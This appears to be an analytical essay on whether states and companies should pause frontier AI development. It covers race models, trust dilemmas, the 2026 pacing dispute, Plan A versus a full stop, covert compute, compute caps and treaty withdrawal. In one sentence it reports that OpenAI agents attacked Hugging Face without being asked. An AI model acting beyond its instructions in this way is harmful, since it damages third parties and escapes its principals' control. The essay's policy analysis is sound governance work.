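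The rule ignores the benefits that people lose while they wait, such as medical treatments. Someone who thinks each year of delay loses 1% of everything at stake should add 1% to the right side, which has the same effect as doubling h. The rule also assumes that signatories would still face their own risk after an outsider had succeeded harmlessly. If that success ended the danger for everyone, signatories should wait while −r′ is greater than h × (d − r). In the example, this extends the wait only slightly, to 8.3 years. However, outsiders would then give signatories a reason to hurry only if the outsiders' AI was more dangerous than the signatories' own.

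### What race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of why people might race even if waiting is safer for everyone. Each of n teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

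When teams know nobody's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), capped at 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ / (e × n). With μ set at 1, the paper's formulas give these results.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows the teams' skill | Disaster risk if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
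| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's skill, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to skimp on safety. But the model covers only how carelessly the AI is built. It assumes that someone will build it and gives no team the option to stop, so it can't be used to judge whether restraint is rational.

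Katzke and Futerman argue that states can rationally refrain from racing. They accept two assumptions common among people who favour a race: that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race is dangerous. Rivals might attack a superintelligence project before it finished, because it would threaten their nuclear deterrents. A system able to overpower every army would be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to end democracy.

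Each state should therefore prefer joint restraint to a race, and should race only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The payoffs to one state might be:

| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's own table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts its explanation.)

If p is the chance that the other state restrains, then with these invented payoffs restraint is better when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which means whenever p is above 11%. Even quite poor inspections could then be good enough. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would restrain.

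Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state builds anyway. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so building looks safer. But the example needs a time limit. If the 20% is spread over ten years and r halves every five years, the decision rule also favours building now. If it is spread over twenty years, the rule favours waiting for about two years. The chance that China will build should also be much smaller if China has signed.

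Roussel and colleagues find a larger role for self-interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state weighs the harm of losing control against the value of winning safely. For two equal states that expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that each will pause alongside the other if it considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state will pause while the other races only if it considers losing control about nine times as bad. They expect a stable pause to be harder with more players. Their model also somewhat overstates the case for pausing, because a state that "pauses" is developing carefully rather than stopping completely, and can still win the race safely.

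*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result, in which players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. The argument is that a player suffers equally whoever causes the disaster, so it can't protect itself by holding back. That conclusion holds only if somebody else is nearly certain to build the AI, which is the premise in dispute.

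*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and adjust their speed. Both face a shared risk whenever their AI gets ahead of safety research, which improves at a fixed rate. They race if the danger is low, but if it is high they hold back without a treaty, because each would lose its future profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels either outcome is stable. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, probably because these companies can respond when a rival speeds up, while the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. An agreement with inspections is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

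The claim that somebody else will build it anyway is most accurate when it comes from a single company. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that three competing companies would go from automated software engineering to superhuman science in 18 months, while under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit they would take 69 months. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of that benefit disappears. Governments can bind all their companies at once, so the same excuse doesn't automatically hold for a state.

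Even a binding agreement between states may become harder to sustain. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. Inspectors then have to work faster, at greater cost. In his example, both countries gain from the agreement until about month 19, or month 25 if they also match each other's safety research. He assumes computing power doubles every six months, so an agreement that limited chip production could last longer.

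His model also shows a weakness in the threat to resume. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may still prefer to wait, and the rival may know this.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

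According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. Karpf objected that Anthropic was already winning the race and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want independent estimates, though they don't make its own estimates wrong.

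In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

In terms of the decision rule, Amodei seems to think that r falls quickly with a little extra time, that h is high if democracies stop, and that d should include authoritarian domination. These views support a short slowdown. For instance, if r started at 20% and halved every year, and h × d were 5% a year, waiting would pay for about a year and a half. (The numbers are invented, not his.)

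The AI Futures Project disagrees mostly about r. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

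With the same 5% a year for outsiders, an r that started at 75% and took five years to halve would justify waiting seven and a half years. The United States could not wait that long alone. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, and halving the rate of copying adds only about three months. Signatories need a deal to bring h down if Lifland is right about r, but they might manage with a short slowdown and tighter export controls if Amodei is right. Neither has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle.

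They also disagree about which measures would cause much delay. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates that the longer wait would postpone fully automated AI research by only about two months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next large training run would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If China keeps racing, Gan finds that making researchers use an older model lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, for the same reason as the monthly risk ceiling. Waiting periods are therefore much safer if both countries adopt them.

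In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he doubts that competent work and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe, which implies a higher r.

MIRI thinks r is close to 100% with present methods, and this makes outsiders matter much less. Suppose r is 95% and falls by one percentage point a year. The left side of the rule is then 0.01 / 0.05, or 20% a year, far more than any plausible outsider hazard under a working agreement. Signatories who are almost sure to fail have little to lose by waiting. MIRI also sees little difference between r and d, since it expects a superintelligence to be disastrous whoever builds it. It thinks partial adoption can suffice because a coalition that controls the chip supply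 could keep h low. That is plausible for most middle powers, but not for China, whose own factories already make enough chips for very large training runs.

Opponents of any slowdown say it would benefit China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". President Trump has expressed the underlying belief as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On this view, h is high whatever the United States does, d is high because Chinese dominance counts as a disaster, and r is low enough to accept. The objection is strong against a long American pause without a deal, but much weaker against a verified joint pause, in which China has to stop too.

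The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has made the opposite charge, that pacing is a tactic against China. From Beijing's point of view, the dangerous outsider is the United States, and a high d includes American dominance. Amodei's proposals give this suspicion some basis. In his first essay he says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and in his second he describes seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that, by agreeing, China would give up its chance to catch up. To persuade such an official, American negotiators would have to offer limits that visibly bind their own companies. The limits might not need to be permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that rivals may only need to trust American restraint until the strategic situation changes, for example because they have gained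 other advantages.

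## Setting limits, reserves and exit terms while outsiders remain

Signatories that choose restraint must decide how strict to be, how long to continue, and what to keep in reserve in case the agreement fails. Strict limits leave outsiders less to copy, but they also hold signatories at a fixed level that outsiders can overtake. Signatories stay ahead under looser limits, but everyone moves closer to the point where AI becomes dangerous.

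### A full stop or slow progress

Plan S, the full stop, would keep everyone from training more capable models for at least three to five years, and members would then resume more slowly than under Plan A. Plan A pauses training for about a year at the start. Its second pause, with AI at the level of top human experts, comes roughly five years into the deal and could continue indefinitely if the safety work failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed Plan A in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

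The project prefers Plan A largely because it expects any deal to fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The last of the START treaties expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40% chance that an AI deal would collapse or become badly weakened within five years. If the deal collapsed after three years, members under Plan A would have had better AIs to help with safety research, while members under Plan S would have gained only time.

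Supporters of Plan S reply that a ban on training anything stronger is a much simpler rule. Under Plan A, regulators have to judge each new model, and a single mistake could be catastrophic even without outsiders. Some also doubt that near-dangerous AI would help much with the hardest safety problems. The same author thinks that if the deal were very likely to last, the two plans would be close in value, and Plan S might be better.

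### When a small project overtakes everyone

Suppose an outsider has 100,000 H100-equivalents and advances at a fifth of a leading company's 2026 pace, like the middle power cut off from new chips. It starts three months behind, and the loss-of-control line is 24 months away. Suppose signatories, under slow progress, advance at 40% of the 2026 pace and stop just short of the line, while some share of their progress leaks to the outsider through published methods. The 40% and the leak shares are invented.

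| Policy | Signatories reach their stopping point | Outsider passes them | Outsider crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | At once | 15 months | 11.3 years |
| Slow progress, one-tenth leaks | 5 years | 10.3 years | 10.3 years |
| Slow progress, half leaks | 5 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

The outsider takes longest to reach the line under the full stop, but it has better models than the signatories for ten of those years. Slow progress keeps the signatories ahead almost to the end, but if half of their progress leaks, the outsider reaches the line five years sooner.

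Plan A therefore needs leaks to be small, but it also makes companies publish their research. It aims to get most of the improvement from more computing, because outsiders can't download chips, and it would ban algorithms that seem too dangerous. But a published technique might also improve the open models that outsiders already have, and nobody could stop an outsider from using a banned algorithm.

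Signatories that were overtaken would still have far more chips on which to run their weaker models, so being overtaken is not a disaster in itself. The worry about Plan S is longer-term. One of Plan A's authors imagines a hidden project with 100,000 chips that by 2040 is a few years from automating AI research, while governments are still arguing about how to resume. He doesn't think it is obvious which plan handles this case better.

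### How Plan A's authors model covert projects

The 1.5% of chips that Plan A allows for is near the pessimistic end of its range. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. Its scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the hidden stock would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

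A member of the team estimated, in a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The team thinks the deal itself has about a 50% chance of dissolving or degrading badly by then. On these estimates, the deal's own weakness is a much stronger reason for haste than hidden projects are.

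Tadepalli's equation allows a rough check of the plan's claim that cheating would take more than a decade. A project with a thirtieth of a company's research compute and equally good staff would need nearly five years to match each year of the company's work. If it also had only a third as many researchers, it would need eight or nine. The claim is therefore plausible if the deal begins while companies are still more than a year or two of full-speed work from the line. If governments signed later than that, a covert project could finish much sooner.

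The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Their estimate assumes competent enforcement and is for cheating by China, a signatory. Another country would have fewer chips to divert, but it could work openly if nobody was willing to stop it.

### Chips left ready for a race

Tom Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that signatories keep adding chips, so AI would advance much faster if the deal failed. The world's stock of computing would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research about five times faster. A transition that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

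The fivefold estimate looks reasonable. By Tadepalli's equation, ten times the research compute makes progress 2.8 times faster if labour stays the same, and ten times faster if the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the chips.

Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and expect to lose its own.

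Davidson doubts this for three reasons. Inspectors might take days to detect cheating, by which time the cheat could have finished its new model or copied it elsewhere. The cheat could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or prepared to defend its sites. He worries most that the victim would decide not to act. By 2040 the victim would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, and so lose most of its own physical economy. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first, but here the same reluctance would protect the cheat.

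The plan also lets countries keep reserve computing power in "cold storage", roughly in proportion to the shares they held before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after mutual destruction, which would give it an extra reason not to destroy anything.

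A reserve of about the pre-deal size is probably enough to deal with outsiders. Suppose signatories stop completely, and an outsider advancing at a fifth of the old pace builds a lead worth 12 months of progress at the old pace before they notice. With that reserve, signatories could resume at the old pace and catch up in 15 months, while the outsider advanced by another three months' worth. A reserve 100 times larger would let them catch up in about two weeks, but they would need that speed only if the outsider was already within three months' progress of the line. Even then, stopping the outsider would be much safer than racing it.

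Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Signatories could add chips later if that seemed safer, but governments would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. Because software leaks to outsiders, he suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, or only on the members' own hardware. This would hinder a sect with 300 chips more than a state with 100,000.

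How much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson accepts that they hardly matter if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone. But if the risk is around 10% because a shortage of chips would prevent runaway research, building 100 times as many chips could make things much worse.

### How far a compute cap must fall

To keep capability constant, signatories have to lower a compute cap as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises. The table shows what MIRI's limits would have to be after two years.

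| Limit at signing | Efficiency rises 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10^24 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Approval above 10^22 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Registration above 16 H100-equivalents | 7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

In an older projection, CNAS estimated that the cost of training a given model would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't change how many operations a model needs, so the rate is too steep to use for a cap in FLOP.

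The last row of the table shows when lowering the cap stops being practical. With sixfold gains, the registration limit falls to a single high-end gaming card, about a third of an H100, in a little over two years, and inspectors would have to register ordinary gamers. This takes three and a half years with threefold gains and nine and a half with 1.5-fold gains. If MIRI's research restrictions could slow the gains from threefold to 1.5-fold, they would keep the cap workable for six more years.

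Scher and colleagues would let the thresholds change after the agreement takes effect and have a technical body coordinate the restrictions. The body would have to work quickly. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the cap has to fall by 36% every three months, far faster than states usually amend a treaty. The body would also have to keep testing how much compute the best known methods need, and it would have to guard the results because the tests could turn up better methods.

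A lower cap doesn't bind outsiders. Under a full stop, it keeps members from drifting towards the line but doesn't slow a holdout that has the same methods. Signatories therefore need to tighten chip exports to non-members as fast as they lower the cap, because chips already shipped become more useful every year.

### How long the limits should last

Finke reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. For AI, he recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation works out when members could safely relax the limits. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

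With a fixed end date, governments don't have to define safety before anyone knows how. But developers who expect governments not to renew can prepare large training runs for the day after. Japan did something similar after giving notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. By the time the limits lapsed two years later, it was designing battleships far above them. An AI agreement would therefore have to restrict preparations as well, or make renewal automatic unless members voted against it.

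### Leaving because of an outsider

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly because of countries outside it. The treaty bound only Washington and Moscow, and when President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in 2001, he said it hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". According to Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026), some strategists had come to see the treaty and other arms treaties as too constraining.

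Finke recommends letting a member withdraw from an AI agreement after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on a case in which a non-signatory that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a site for them. Signatories would want to be free to train again before the site is ready. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could leave them waiting while the outsider caught up.

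The argument assumes that signatories notice on the first day, that their own chips are ready, and that both sides need equally long to train. Without the first and third assumptions, the rule becomes:

longest safe notice = building time + extra training time − detection time

Extra training time is how much longer the outsider's run takes than the signatories'. The table assumes a limit of 10^26 FLOP and that signatories have 100,000 H100-equivalents ready, enough to finish a run at the limit in about a month. The detection times are guesses.

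| Outsider | Building time | Extra training time | Detection time | Longest safe notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, Finke's case | 4 months | None | None | 4 months |
| The same, noticed later | 4 months | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| The same, built twice as fast | 2 months | None | 1 month | 1 month |
| 100,000 chips already running | None | None | 1 month | No notice is short enough |
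| 10,000 chips already running | None | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |

Four months is too long if the outsider builds faster or seizes a running data centre. Finke acknowledges that building times could shorten and that the calculation would change if signatories could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power.

An outsider could reach a legal limit well before it reaches the danger line. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is so low that about 330 chips could reach it in 100 days, and the resulting model would be no better than those people can already download. A middle power with 100,000 chips would still need about four years to cross even the nearer loss-of-control line, so signatories could accept much longer notice periods. China is the exception because it might need only nine months.

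A short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave for its own reasons. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large clusters, which protects members from each other but leaves a departing state unable to compete with an outsider. It would be safer to keep the twelve-month notice for individual withdrawal and add a fast procedure for members to raise the limits together. They could then respond to an outsider without ending the inspections that keep them from racing each other.

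A member might also try to leave without using the withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. But the convention covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. A member would find this argument much harder to use if the agreement included the possibility of being overtaken and set out a response.

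### Signs that should trigger a review

Members could agree in advance to meet and reconsider the limits if certain signs appear. Each sign can mislead, though, and gives somebody an excuse to reopen them.

| Sign | How it could be a false alarm | How a member could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gathers 100,000 H100-equivalents | The chips serve ordinary cloud customers | Exaggerating the count to justify leaving |
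| An undeclared site draws more than 10 megawatts | It is a cryptocurrency mine or a factory | Sabotaging a trade rival's industry |
| An outsider's model matches the members' best | Its developer trained it towards the benchmarks | Letting a restrained company's lobbyists choose the tests |
| The compute needed for a fixed capability suddenly drops | The new method works only on a few tasks | Publicising a weak result to show that limits are hopeless |
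| Experienced researchers move to a non-member or disappear from public view | They changed careers or retired | Harassing emigrants and political opponents |
| An AI causes serious harm | An ordinary criminal misused an old model | Staging an incident to keep the limits in place |
| Safety research stops making progress | Its measures miss the useful work | Cutting its funding and then blaming the agreement |

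Finke himself raises the possibility of staged incidents as an objection to relaxing limits only after a quiet period. The row on safety research follows from the decision rule, under which waiting is worthwhile only while signatories' own risk keeps falling.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that signs like these are much weaker than the ones nuclear deterrence relies on. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but for AI a government may have only a panel of experts who disagree. A leader could also destroy the other side's data centres for some unrelated advantage, as China might if it thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. The critique adds that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that stage. In the scenario, Chinese regulators accept a new technique that American regulators want to ban, and the two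 presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than what exists now, and that the team would welcome a better one.

As a partial remedy, any member could demand a review, but the limits would change only if two independent kinds of evidence, such as sales records and satellite images, supported the change. The founders could still disagree about the evidence. Requiring both founders to consent would prevent either from using weak evidence to escape the limits, but it would also let either block a response to a real threat. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on measures that start automatically and are easy to reverse, such as a temporary halt to chip exports to the suspected country.
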